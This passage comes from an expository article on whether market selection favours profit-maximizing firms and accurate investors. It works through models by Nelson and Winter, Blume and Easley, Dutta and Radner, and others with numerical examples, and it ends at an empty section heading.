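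Routines also last because they settle conflicts. Managers and workers want different things, and the routine is a truce between them. A manager who changes it may restart the conflict. For these reasons Nelson and Winter expected a firm, as a first approximation, to keep doing what it has done before. The choices open to it are few and specific to that firm, and it makes most of them automatically by following its routines.

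Firms usually search for something better when they run into trouble. In one of their examples, a sales manager notices that sales of a product have been falling and asks an assistant to find out why. She discovers that almost all of the fall is in the Southeast. The cause may be a few poor salespeople, or it may be the start of a change in demand that will soon reach other regions, in which case the firm may redesign the product. A routine response to a problem can therefore lead to an innovation. Firms can also make searching a routine, for example by spending 4 per cent of sales on research every year. But the results remain unpredictable, and a firm can seldom compare what it found with the best it could have found.

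A new routine spreads when the firms that use it grow and when other firms imitate it. Nelson and Winter therefore kept Alchian's combination of selection, imitation, and trial and error, but added the persistence of firms' habits. Their theory doesn't rule out Friedman's result. In one of their models, firms that finance growth from retained earnings (profits kept in the business) end up behaving as maximizers, because the model includes the conditions needed for that result.

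Calculation is one routine among others in this theory. Some firms have an operations research group, which builds mathematical models to find the best decision. Nelson and Winter thought such a group would affect what the firm does, as a new steelmaking process would, but would not make its decisions optimal. In their view, "only God knows what policy truly would be optimal," and the best policy in the group's model might be worse in practice than the policy it replaced.

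The theory lacks one of the main attractions of Friedman's approach, which is that economists can make predictions without looking inside the firm. Nelson and Winter need to know the firm's routines. That makes Hall and Hitch's interviews relevant again as evidence of what rules firms follow, though not of how well the rules work. Nelson and Winter thought the theory most natural for firms that provide much the same goods or services for a long time, and less so for research laboratories and consulting firms, whose main business is change. They also admitted that their models assume firms can expand by copying their routines perfectly, which real firms can't always do.

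### The meaning of "maximizing"

Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, re-examined Winter's conditions in light of newer work on evolution. He extended the criticism by asking what rational or maximizing behaviour means, and concluded that the answer is not straightforward in an evolutionary setting.

The chair workshops show why. The owner who commissions research makes the better pricing decisions, but the daughter who charges her father's price makes more money. A third owner who makes less than either of them but reinvests all of it may eventually have the most workshops. Each is best by a different measure, so an economist who calls whichever one survives the maximizer will always find that maximizers survive, but this finding will imply nothing about prices. To draw a conclusion about prices, the economist has to define maximization before seeing who survives, and the definition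 has to specify the period over which profit counts and the options open to the firm.

Writing about his disagreements with Blaug, Vromen defends the more modest position that competition is plausibly an evolutionary process, and he uses Nelson and Winter's theory to support his case that rigorous formal models can teach us something about real markets. This helps answer the charge that the selection story is a mere analogy. It also avoids much of Hodgson's difficulty, because selection only needs some firms to be more profitable than others, and we can often observe that without knowing what the maximum would have been. But it supports only Alchian's expectation that surviving firms will tend to be better than those they replaced, not Friedman's conclusion that they are close to the maximum.

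The philosopher Lagueux (1998), in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, objects to economists who appeal to both selection and rational choice. He imagines a university that fills a few posts by a difficult examination. The candidates it selects are far cleverer than the average person, but nobody needs Darwin to explain this, because the candidates worked hard to do well and the committee wanted the best. Darwin explained how living things became well adapted without anyone intending it. So economists who attribute firms' efficiency to their owners' intelligent pursuit of profit shouldn't also attribute it to selection in Darwin's sense.

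Lagueux is right that evidence for one explanation isn't evidence for the other. But an industry can change in both ways at once, as Alchian's laundries might after a rise in wages. It matters how much of the change came from owners who bought machines in time and how much from closures, because owners who calculate will respond to the next change much faster.

### What the market selects

*The Firm as an Interactor* uses two terms from the philosophy of biology to distinguish the selection of firms from the selection of the rules they follow. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on copies of itself. An interactor, such as an animal, meets its environment as a whole, and its success determines which replicators spread. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that habits and routines are replicators in an economy, and that firms can be interactors.

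Since a firm prospers or fails as a whole, its bad routines can spread along with its good ones. A workshop with a popular design may open ten branches that all copy its poor pricing rule. Biologists call this hitchhiking. The design and the pricing rule are correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. An economist who studied only the design would overestimate how well competition selects prices. Friedman's conclusion about prices would be safer if rivals could copy the design without the pricing rule, because competition could then select each one separately.

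Selection can also act on units smaller than the firm. A firm's success depends on cooperation among people whose interests differ, and *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm* treats firms as solutions to the problem of getting such people to cooperate. Competition between firms rewards cooperation, but competition for pay and promotion inside the firm may not. Schulz (2016), in *Firms, agency, and evolution*, examined the argument that we should regard firms as agents in their own right because markets select them as coherent units. In his model of selection among firms and offices in a competitive market, the market selects firms this way in some cases but not in others.

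An example shows how it could go either way. Suppose that salespeople who give customers unnecessary discounts sell more and get promoted, so their colleagues copy them, although the discounts reduce the firm's profit. Two firms have 100 salespeople each. In the careful firm 20 give such discounts, and in the careless firm 80 do. A year later, the share has risen to 25 per cent in the careful firm and 84 per cent in the careless one.

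If the careful firm has meanwhile grown to 200 salespeople and the careless one has shrunk to 50, there are 92 discounters among 250 salespeople. Their share of the industry has fallen from 50 to 37 per cent, even though it rose inside both firms, because competition between the firms has been stronger than imitation within them. But if the careful firm has grown only to 120 and the careless one is still at 100, there are 114 discounters among 220 salespeople, or 52 per cent. The more profitable firm has grown faster, yet the habit that reduces profit has become more common in the industry. In that industry, an economist would predict the discounts better by looking at what gets a salesperson promoted than by assuming that the firm maximizes profit.

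## Mathematical models of selection among firms

Verbal arguments about selection usually leave out how fast firms grow, how their growth affects prices, and whether profit means what a firm earns or what its owners take out. A mathematical model has to specify all three. Nelson and Winter's assumptions lead to an industry of profit maximizers. Models with different assumptions have produced prices that never settle, efficient firms that lose to inefficient ones, and maximizers that are certain to go bankrupt.

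### Fixed prices and unlimited entry

In the Nelson and Winter model most favourable to the selection argument, every firm can use the same technology, grows by reinvesting its profits, and faces prices that never change. Blume and Easley explain that the same behaviour is then the most profitable in every period, so the firms that behave that way come to dominate. Even if the other firms never make a loss, they grow more slowly, so their share of the industry shrinks towards zero.

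Selection can favour maximizers even if firms don't grow. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry of firms that make similar but not identical products. One firm enters each period, whether or not there is any profit to make. It picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its losses have used up its past profits. As firms enter, prices fall. Luo proves that if firms are small enough relative to the market and entry is cheap enough, almost all the firms left in the long run produce close to their profit-maximizing output and have the best technology and the most favourable demand.

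Luo's result is close to Enke's argument. Alchian doubted that any firm would find the optimum, but if random entrants keep arriving, some will eventually come near it. If one entrant in a thousand comes close enough and ten firms enter each year, though, one turns up only about once a century. Luo's firms also face no random swings in costs or demand, so a firm that has found the right output can't fail because of an unlucky year.

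### Prices that move as firms grow

Koopmans wanted economists to model selection itself because he thought it implies profit maximization only "in certain circumstances". Nelson and Winter saw one reason why selection might not lead to profit maximization. Prices change as firms grow, so the decision rule that earns the most at current prices may not keep earning the most.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, tested Koopmans's objection with a model of a whole economy. Workers sell an input to firms, each with a single owner. A firm buys the input with money kept from its last sales, and its output is ready one period later. Nobody can lend money or invest in another owner's firm.

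In this economy, a firm's survival depends on the return it earns and on its owner's patience, since patient owners reinvest more. If two owners are equally patient and have the same technology, a profit maximizer drives out a firm that keeps doing worse by a clear margin. So Friedman's claim about which firms survive holds here if owners are equally patient, but not between firms that make different things. If an inefficient firm is the only producer of something people want, the price of its product rises as its output shrinks, and the firm never disappears.

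The economy as a whole may still look nothing like the textbook one. Suppose two firms make cups and saucers from clay. From a tonne of clay, the cup firm makes 1 unit of cups and 0.1 of saucers, and the saucer firm makes 1 unit of saucers and 0.001 of cups. If the cup firm has had a good year, it can buy most of the clay, so the next year there are too many cups. People want cups and saucers in roughly equal numbers, so the price of cups collapses and that of saucers soars. The saucer firm can then buy most of the clay, and the following year there are too many saucers.

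These swings die out if people are fairly willing to buy more of whichever good is cheaper. They persist if a 10 per cent change in relative prices shifts the proportions people buy by less than about 4 per cent. If the shift is about 3.3 per cent, Blume and Easley's equations give a cycle in which the cup firm buys 36 per cent of the clay one year and 79 per cent the next, although the efficient share is 54 per cent every year. If people are even less flexible, the swings become chaotic and never settle into a regular cycle.

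Both firms are maximizers, in that they get as much as their technology allows out of the money they have. The problem is that money stays in the firm that earned it. An investor who foresaw the swing would move capital out of cups before the price collapsed, but nobody in this economy can do that.

The outcome can be worse with four firms. Blume and Easley added two firms with inferior technologies, meaning that the original firms could together produce more of both goods from the same clay. When people want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, only the two inferior firms survive. They are less specialized, so price swings affect them less and their capital grows more steadily. Erratic growth is a disadvantage because a firm that loses half its capital in one year and gains 50 per cent in the next has only three-quarters of what it started with. In a similar economy that contained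 only the two inferior firms, an entrepreneur with the better cup technology lost everything even after starting with a third of all the capital. Merging the two original firms would have solved the problem, since the merged firm could divide its capital correctly between cups and saucers.

Blume and Easley found these patterns by running their equations on a computer for chosen technologies and preferences. The examples refute the general claim that selection leads to the textbook outcome, but we can't infer from them how often real industries behave this way. The examples require goods that people hardly substitute for one another and capital that can't move between firms.

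### Letting investors choose

A capital market, in which people can invest in any firm, should help with the second problem. If all investors forecast correctly, it removes the problem, because they put their money into the most profitable firms from the start. A firm that doesn't maximize profit then opens only if no maximizing firm has the same technology. But in that case selection plays no part, because investors have already chosen the firms that it was supposed to favor.

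Investors who forecast badly can keep a bad firm going for as long as their money lasts, as Friedman had allowed when he mentioned resources from outside. Blume and Easley's example adds a wasteful firm that gets 20 per cent less than the saucer firm from the same clay. A mistaken investor always puts seven-eighths of his money into cups and the rest into the wasteful firm. A rival investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody forecast correctly.

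The rival can do worse by looking too far ahead. The prices he expects don't hold because the mistaken investor is in the market, and too little money goes into cups. The mistaken investor profits from this because he has put most of his money there. In the example, the rival takes over the whole market only if he starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth. Otherwise his share keeps moving between about 38 and 71 per cent, and the wasteful firm stays open.

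The example depends on how the rival divides his money when prices are not what he expected. Blume and Easley say that other rules for dividing it would let him win from any starting point. He would also win in examples of this kind if he could predict the effects of everyone else's mistakes, but they think it unreasonable to assume that such an investor exists, since he would need to know a great deal about those mistakes. Economists have built separate models of which investors survive.

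### Why a profit maximizer goes bankrupt

Blume and Easley's model has no randomness. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) makes earnings random and reaches a conclusion even less favourable to Friedman. In this model, a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail, while many firms that don't maximize profit have a chance of lasting forever.

Dutta and Radner defined profit as the money that owners take out of the firm, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. They rejected earnings as the definition because a firm would then maximize profit by never paying its owners anything. Every pound it kept would lower its risk of bankruptcy, so it might last a very long time.

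Suppose a workshop has £50,000 in the bank and earns £1,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of about £4,500, so it loses money in about two months out of five. In thousands of pounds, its initial capital y is 50, its average monthly earnings m are 1, and their variance s is 20. Cumulative earnings follow Brownian motion, meaning they build up through many tiny random changes, each independent of the ones before. The workshop fails when its capital reaches zero.

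A cautious owner might take out a constant £500 a month, so the payout w is 0.5. The chance that the workshop ever fails is then

exp(−2(m − w)y / s) = exp(−2.5)

or about 8 per cent. The workshop can escape failure altogether because on average it keeps £500 a month. As its savings grow, a run of losses has to be longer and longer to wipe them out. The danger falls so quickly that the chance of failing at any time in the future still adds up to only 8 per cent.

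Dutta and Radner proved that an owner who wants to maximize profit does best to set a ceiling on the firm's capital, take nothing out while capital is below it, and pay out anything above it. When capital is low, a pound kept in the firm is worth more to the owner than a pound taken out, because it could save a business with good prospects. Each extra pound kept is worth less than the one before, and the ceiling is the level at which another pound is worth the same to the owner in the firm as out of it.

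Because of the ceiling, the workshop's savings never exceed a fixed amount, however long it has been in business. Whenever its capital is at the ceiling, there is some chance that losses will bring it down to zero before it gets back up. That chance may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink with time, and the workshop faces it again and again without end. So it will fail eventually. Starting from a ceiling b, its average life is

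(s / 2m²) × (exp(2mb / s) − 1) − b / m

With a ceiling of £50,000, this comes to 10 × (exp(5) − 1) − 50, or about 1,424 months. That is almost 119 years.

The best ceiling depends on how heavily owners discount the future. The table shows the best ceiling and the resulting average life for the same workshop, using Dutta and Radner's formulas.

| Discount rate per month | Best ceiling | Average life, starting at the ceiling |
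|---|---|---|
| 0.68% | £50,000 | 1,424 months |
| 1% | £42,000 | 607 months |
| 2% | £29,000 | 138 months |
| 5% | £15,000 | 21 months |

At the top row's discount rate of about 8 per cent a year, the result matters little in practice, since few industries stay the same for 119 years. After a century, a little over 40 of every 100 maximizing workshops would still be open, along with about 92 of every 100 that pay out a steady £500. Maximizers would still make up nearly a third of the survivors. They disappear much sooner if owners are impatient or if earnings vary more around the same average.

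A firm that is certain to fail can also be very similar to one that may last forever. Suppose an owner sets a ceiling of £100,000 when £50,000 would be best. By the same formulas, the workshop is still certain to fail, but only after about 18,000 years on average. Starting with £50,000 in the bank, it would be worth about £114,000 to its owner, compared with £148,000 under the best policy. An industry could consist entirely of such firms throughout any period an economist would study. In practice, how quickly firms fail matters more than whether they eventually do, and moderate caution can delay failure greatly.

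### Would anyone finance the cautious firm?

Dutta and Radner also made firms compete for money, because Friedman's defenders can reply that nobody would invest in a firm that doesn't maximize profit. At a discount rate of 0.68 per cent, the maximizing workshop's payouts are worth about £148,000 today, and the cautious workshop's about £70,000. Both exceed the £50,000 that investors put in, so either workshop can raise the money if each pound invested elsewhere would buy only future payouts worth a pound today.

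Investors insist on full profit maximization only if there are enough equally good firms, all run by maximizers, to absorb all the available money. Dutta and Radner think it more realistic that opportunities differ from firm to firm. In that case the best firms can attract investment without fully maximizing profit, and their managers can use this slack to improve the firm's chances of survival. Some slack remains if other firms can copy the best technology only after a delay, but none remains if they can copy it immediately and without limit.

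The result holds even when new firms keep opening. If one maximizing workshop and one cautious workshop open every month, the number of maximizing workshops levels off at about 1,424, because failures eventually balance openings. The number of cautious workshops grows without limit, because about 92 of every 100 never close. Over time, maximizers become a negligible fraction of all firms. This calculation doesn't limit how many firms customers will support, and Dutta and Radner did not model competition for customers. Their preliminary work suggested that such competition guarantees neither the survival of maximizers nor their failure.

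The assumption that a firm closes when its money runs out is more questionable. The failed workshop has had bad luck, but it will still earn £1,000 a month on average, so somebody should be willing to put in more money. Dutta and Radner answer that raising new money is costly, and if it costs more after each crisis, the owner will eventually give up. They also point out that investors often can't tell bad luck from bad management. Such investors may do best to replace any manager whose losses reach a certain level, and that rule would eventually remove every maximizing manager.

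Takeovers are a stronger objection. Suppose the cautious workshop has done well for twenty years and has £170,000 in the bank. Its investors will still get only £500 a month, an income worth about £74,000 today. A buyer who paid them a little more than £74,000 could take £120,000 out of the bank the same day and still own a workshop worth £148,000. A firm therefore becomes a more attractive takeover target as it hoards more cash.

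Dutta and Radner acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. They note that takeovers are expensive, since buyers must pay for large blocks of shares and may lose the knowledge of the departing managers. If the costs are high enough, no takeover happens, and at moderate costs the threat would limit hoarding without ending it. But even hoarding up to a ceiling of, say, £100,000 gives a firm an enormous survival advantage. So takeovers weaken the result more for firms that hoard cash without limit than for firms that are only somewhat too careful.

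Dutta and Radner's disagreement with Nelson and Winter is partly about what "profit" means. Nelson and Winter use the word for earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that the market would select fully rational maximizers of profit in that sense. The dispute is then over whether the owner who counts as the maximizer is one who wants the firm to earn as much as possible or one who wants to be as rich as possible. Friedman's readers usually want to predict prices and output, and how much cash a firm keeps may matter little for that. But someone who assumed profit maximization to predict dividends or bankruptcies would be badly wrong.

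### People who play for survival

Dutta and Radner's result requires that some owners care about survival for its own sake. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people do. Each participant controlled an account whose balance moved up and down at random, slightly more often up than down. At the start of each round the participant set a ceiling, and the computer paid out any money above it. If the balance reached zero, the account was bankrupt for the rest of the round. Rounds ended at random, and the participant lost any money still in the account.

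The instructions, reprinted in Oprea's (2014) online supplement, told participants that they would be paid only for withdrawals, which they could keep even if they went bankrupt. They played dozens of rounds, so they had plenty of practice. The most profitable ceiling was 7 in both main versions of the game. In one version, that ceiling also gave a good chance of survival, and people moved decisively towards it. In the other, it made bankruptcy likely, and people persistently kept too much money in the account.

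Oprea's calculations rule out ordinary caution as the explanation for the high ceilings. Money in the account could be lost through bad luck or the sudden end of the round, while withdrawn money was safe. A person who disliked risk should therefore have set a ceiling below 7, and someone who could not bear any risk should have set it at zero, which meant certain bankruptcy and a safe payment. The typical participant set the ceiling too high, and so earned less on average and faced more uncertainty about earnings.

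Oprea concluded that many people have a bias towards survival. Changing the feedback, the wording and the numbers did not eliminate it. If business owners share this bias, the variety that Dutta and Radner's argument needs is easy to find. But the participants did not compete with each other for customers or investors, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them would have survived in a market.

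### Harming rivals more than oneself

Selection can also favour what Schaffer called "spiteful" behaviour, in which a firm gives up some profit to reduce its rival's profit by more. Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price of 120 minus their total output. If each makes 40 units, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm raises its output to 60, the price falls to 20, so that firm earns 1,200 and its rival earns 800.

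| Output of firm A | Output of firm B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Firm A has given up 400 in profit but reduced firm B's profit by 800. If the firm with less money closes, firm A has improved its position. Firm B maximized its profit at the start and has not changed its output since. Whenever the price is above cost, the firm that sells more units earns more, so producing more than its rival gives a firm an advantage.

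The advantage matters less in a large industry. With two firms, maximizers would produce 80 units in total, while spiteful firms that kept trying to outdo each other would produce 120. With eleven firms, maximizers would produce 110, so a prediction that assumed maximization would be off by only 10 units if the firms were spiteful. This supports Machlup's observation that the argument over marginalism was mostly about industries with few firms.

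Firms can reach the same outcome without spite. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most. Suppose both firms make 40 units and firm A tries 60 by mistake. Firm A earns 1,200 and firm B earns 800, so firm B copies firm A. Both make 60, the price drops to zero, and neither earns anything. If firm A then cuts its output to 50, the price rises to 10, but firm A earns 500 and firm B earns 600, so firm A copies firm B and returns to 60.

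In the long run, copying brings the price down to marginal cost. Economists call this the Walrasian outcome, after Léon Walras, and usually expect it when there are many firms. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to several other situations, including the use of a shared resource. Neither of the two firms here is maximizing its profit, since either could earn 900 instead of nothing by cutting its output to 30. But an economist who saw only the price would think they were perfect competitors, each maximizing its profit.

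Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the result breaks down if the firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose firm B has a cost of 1 per unit and firm A still has none. Both make 50 units, so the price is 20. If firm A cuts its output to 49, it earns 1,029 and firm B earns 1,000. Firm B then copies the cut, although firm A earned more only because of its lower costs. Copying can now push output down as well as up, and over time the firms will spend some periods at every output that both could choose.

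But when Apesteguia and colleagues ran the experiment with people, the Walrasian outcome still predicted the market well. So a small cost difference that overturns the mathematical result may have little effect on what people do. How long they play may matter more. In a later experiment, Friedman (a different Friedman), Huck and colleagues found that players tended to imitate at first but moved away from imitation as they learned.

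## Mathematical models of selection among investors

A badly run firm can last as long as its investors' money does, so Blume and Easley ask which investors survive, rather than which firms. The financial economist Paul Cootner had already argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would carry more weight in the market and bring prices closer to their true values. For a long time nobody checked this with a formal model.

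Economists have since built models that bear more directly on coherence than the models of firms do, because most traders in the newer models are expected utility maximizers. Such a trader is coherent, but her probabilities can be badly wrong, and she may care little about the future. The models can therefore show whether coherence is enough for survival and whether it is necessary.

### Coherent bettors who go broke

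Suppose a bookmaker offers even money on a bet that wins with probability 0.6, and will take the bet again and again. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time multiplies it by 1 + f when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. In the long run she wins about 60 per cent of her bets, so her wealth grows per bet at the rate

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

Her long-run growth rate is highest, at about 2 per cent a bet, when she stakes 20 per cent. Economists call the stake with the fastest long-run growth the Kelly rule, after J. L. Kelly, who published it in 1956. The table shows what happens to £100 over 100 bets.

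| Share of wealth staked | Average wealth | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £724 | £450 |
| 20% | £5,050 | £749 |
| 40% | about £220,000 | £78 |
| 100% | about £8.3 billion | £0 |

Average wealth rises with the stake because each pound staked returns £1.20 on average. But when stakes are large, the high average comes from a few very lucky bettors. Someone who stakes everything on every bet has less than a 1 per cent chance of still having money after ten bets, and if she carries on she is almost certain to lose it all.

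She is nonetheless an expected utility maximizer, who values every extra pound equally. So is the bettor who stakes 20 per cent, for whom an extra pound is worth half as much when she is twice as rich (logarithmic utility). For some tastes between the two, staking 40 per cent maximizes expected utility, but it slowly leads to ruin. None of these bettors contradicts herself or misjudges the odds, so coherence and accurate beliefs together don't guarantee survival.

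### When the traders set the odds

The bookmaker's odds are fixed, but in a financial market the odds are the prices, which depend on what other traders do. Blume and Easley (1992) showed that selection in such a market favours the rule that makes a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest. If one trader's rule is best by this measure, she ends up with all the wealth, and prices come to reflect her beliefs alone. A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and a savings rate as high as anyone's has such a rule. But a rational trader can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

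Suppose, for example, that each year is either wet or dry, with a 60 per cent chance of being wet, and that traders can buy tickets on either outcome. All the money goes into a pool, which the holders of the winning tickets share. Dora knows that the chance of a wet year is 60 per cent, while Emil thinks it is 50 per cent. Each starts with £100 and bets everything each year. Because both have logarithmic utility, they divide their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs.

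In the first year Dora puts £60 on wet and Emil £50, so £110 of the £200 is on wet, and a ticket that pays £1 in a wet year costs 55p. This price is the average of their beliefs about the chance of a wet year, weighted by wealth. If the year is wet, Dora ends with £109 and Emil with £91. If it is dry, she has £89 and he has £111. Dora's wealth relative to Emil's rises by 20 per cent in a wet year and falls by 20 per cent in a dry one, as if she were the Kelly bettor. After 100 years, 60 of them wet, she has £176 and he has £24, and the ticket costs about 59p.

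A statistician who began by giving equal weight to Dora's and Emil's views, and revised the weights by Bayes' rule (the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence), would also have reached 59 per cent. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, prove that shares of wealth change exactly as the statistician's probabilities do. The changes in wealth also follow the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads when it does better than average. Norman shows that this holds more generally for consumption when traders have logarithmic utility.

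So the price can become accurate even if no trader learns anything. Finestone (2022), in *Darwinian rational expectations*, uses this kind of reasoning to defend the assumption that people make no systematic forecasting errors, treating rationality as a property of the market, not of individuals. But in the long run the price can be no more accurate than the beliefs of the traders who end up with the money.

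If nobody is right, selection can make the price worse. If Dora is replaced by Flora, who believes that 70 per cent of years are wet, her error and Emil's cancel when they have equal wealth, and the price is exactly 60p. But Emil's belief is slightly closer to the truth by the measure that governs growth, so after swinging between the two beliefs for a very long time, the price will settle at 50p. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this weakness in earlier models, where the benefit of averaging opposite errors is lost because selection leaves a single winner. It gives conditions under which the benefit lasts if some traders let the market consensus influence their beliefs in a way that is not fully rational.

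### Why accurate beliefs win, and when patience beats them

The 1992 result assumed that all traders save by the same rule. Under that assumption, if nobody uses the logarithmic rule, the traders who prosper most need not be the ones who forecast best. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions*, let traders choose how much to save and found that when traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, extended this to any economy with bounded total income and complete markets, meaning that traders can buy a claim on every possible future outcome.

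The reason is that people sell claims on futures they think impossible. Over a long enough period, 60 per cent of years will be wet. Emil is certain that the proportion will be close to 50 per cent, so he will give up everything he would have had in a future with 60 per cent wet years in exchange for more in the futures he expects. Dora correctly expects 60 per cent, so she gladly makes the trade.

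In these economies, a trader's attitude to risk has no effect on whether she survives. The bookmaker example falls outside these models, which assume that an extra pound becomes enormously valuable as a person's spending approaches zero, so nobody would stake everything. Total income is also bounded, so no trader can grow rich without limit at a bookmaker's expense.

Patience does matter. Blume and Easley combine it with accuracy in a survival index:

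s = ln β − Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to next year relative to this one. In the sum over possible outcomes, p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the trader's own estimate. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. For Emil it is 0.020. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. A trader with logarithmic utility saves a fraction β of her wealth each year, so if Dora saves 95 per cent and Emil 98 per cent, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Emil will end up with all the wealth, and the price will settle at 50p. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists a correlation between patience and beliefs among the circumstances in which markets may not select for accuracy, since selection for patience can then also favour mistaken beliefs.

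Selection continues even among traders who all eventually learn the truth. Suppose two traders update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and differ only in that one has more unknown quantities to estimate. Both become accurate, but the one with more to estimate learns more slowly, which is enough to drive her out of the market. The penalty for one unnecessary unknown grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so it can be large after thousands of years and hardly noticeable after ten.

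### Traders who can't bet against a mistake

Selection for accuracy requires that accurate traders can bet against inaccurate ones. In an example by Blume and Easley, two equally patient traders with the same tastes can buy only one asset, which doubles in value every period. One trader knows this, but the other thinks it triples. Their tastes lead them to save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. His wealth grows by half relative to hers every period. If they start with equal wealth, she has less than 3 per cent of their combined wealth after nine periods.

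Spending three-quarters of her wealth each period is the best choice for her given what the asset really earns, but it also makes her disappear. If traders could also buy a separate claim that paid only when the asset tripled, she could sell such claims to the optimist and never have to pay out. In a more complicated version of the example that adds these claims, the optimist disappears instead.

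Blume and Easley acknowledge that they chose the numbers to produce this outcome. The optimist's advantage also depends on tastes, since some people save less when they expect a higher return, and the same optimism would drive them out of the market. But the problem arises in other models too. Beker and Chattopadhyay studied economies whose only assets are money and one risky investment, and found a case in which a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out. In their economies, some trader is often driven out, and beliefs don't determine which one.

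Complete markets, however, select accurate traders by letting the others, like Emil, voluntarily bet their wealth away. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge markets when people disagree about the odds, and describes circumstances that favour restricting what they can trade. The argument concerns welfare, but it also explains why real markets may not be complete, because a society might prefer to keep people like Emil solvent.

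### Overconfident traders

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) argued in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* that "noise traders", who trade on mistaken or meaningless signals, can earn more on average than rational traders. Because noise traders' beliefs change unpredictably, betting against them is risky, and rational traders hold back. The noise traders then bear more of the risk they create and earn a higher return for it. But the model fixes the number of noise traders in advance, and a high average return doesn't imply survival, since someone who repeatedly stakes everything on favorable bets can have a high average return and still almost certainly go broke.

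*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) presents a second model, in which wealth accumulates. Noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are can, with a probability close to one, come to hold most of the wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend too much.

In the bookmaker's bet, a mistaken belief can make a bettor's wealth grow faster. Suppose two bettors are equally cautious, and much more cautious than the Kelly bettor. One knows that the chance of winning is 60 per cent. She stakes 5 per cent of her wealth, which grows by 0.9 per cent a bet. The other wrongly thinks that the chance is 80 per cent. His overconfidence makes up for his caution and brings his stake to 17 per cent, close to the Kelly stake, so his wealth grows by 2 per cent a bet.

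Blume and Easley object that in the 1991 model the noise traders don't affect prices, so the two groups are not really trading with each other. Suppose the two bettors used Dora and Emil's pool instead. As the overconfident one grew richer, his money would push the price of a wet ticket towards 80p. Dry tickets would cost little more than 20p, though they pay out in 40 per cent of years, and the accurate bettor could profit by buying them. The objection is strong where mistaken traders are numerous enough to move prices. It is weaker for a small group in a large market, which has little more effect on prices than the bettor has on the bookmaker's odds, at least until the group has grown rich. *On the survival of overconfident traders in a competitive securities market* adds that overconfident traders can also do better than rational ones at exploiting mispricing caused by others.

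Blume and Easley also object to the claim that noise traders can thrive as a group although each of them eventually fails. Suppose a million people each start with £1 and always stake everything on the bookmaker's bet. After 27 bets about one of them will be left, with £134 million, while a million Kelly bettors will have about £3 million between them. But the chance that anybody in the first group is left after 60 bets is about 1 in 20 million. The calculation by De Long and colleagues depends on having infinitely many bettors, so that there is always a lucky survivor. Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but real markets have only run for a finite time, and after 27 bets one of the people who staked everything might well hold most of the money.

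### How long selection takes

The closer Emil's estimate is to the truth, the longer Dora takes to pull ahead of him. Starting from equal wealth, she needs about 109 years to reach nine-tenths of the total if he thinks that 50 per cent of years are wet, about 430 if he thinks 55 per cent, and more than 2,600 if he thinks 58 per cent. Halving his error roughly quadruples the time. Luck can delay her further. Even when he is wrong by ten percentage points, he has about an 18 per cent chance of being richer than she is after a century.

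Selection is no quicker in stock markets for many kinds of mistake. Suppose a share index rises by 6 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Two investors with logarithmic utility are identical except that one knows this average and the other believes it is 8 per cent. In complete markets, the mistaken investor's share of their combined wealth would take about 440 years to fall from a half to a tenth. Trading every day wouldn't speed this up, because a day's price change is very weak evidence about a yearly average. Selection is fast only when a trader repeats the same error on many independent bets. If Emil made his mistake about a new event every day, the 109 years would become 109 days.

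Yan came to a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), where some investors misjudge the average growth rate of the economy. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones cannot survive forever, but in calibrations selection against them is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate.

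This happens because economic growth affects how much people save. Suppose total income grows by 3 per cent a year and Dora and Emil are equally patient. When income doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much to Emil as before, but only a quarter as much to Dora. Since both expect to be richer later, Dora has more reason than Emil to spend now. This puts her at a disadvantage of about 3 per cent a year, while his error puts him at a disadvantage of only about 2 per cent, so he wins. Blume and Easley point out that the effect has little to do with risk, because it would occur even if the future were certain.

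### Traders without coherent preferences

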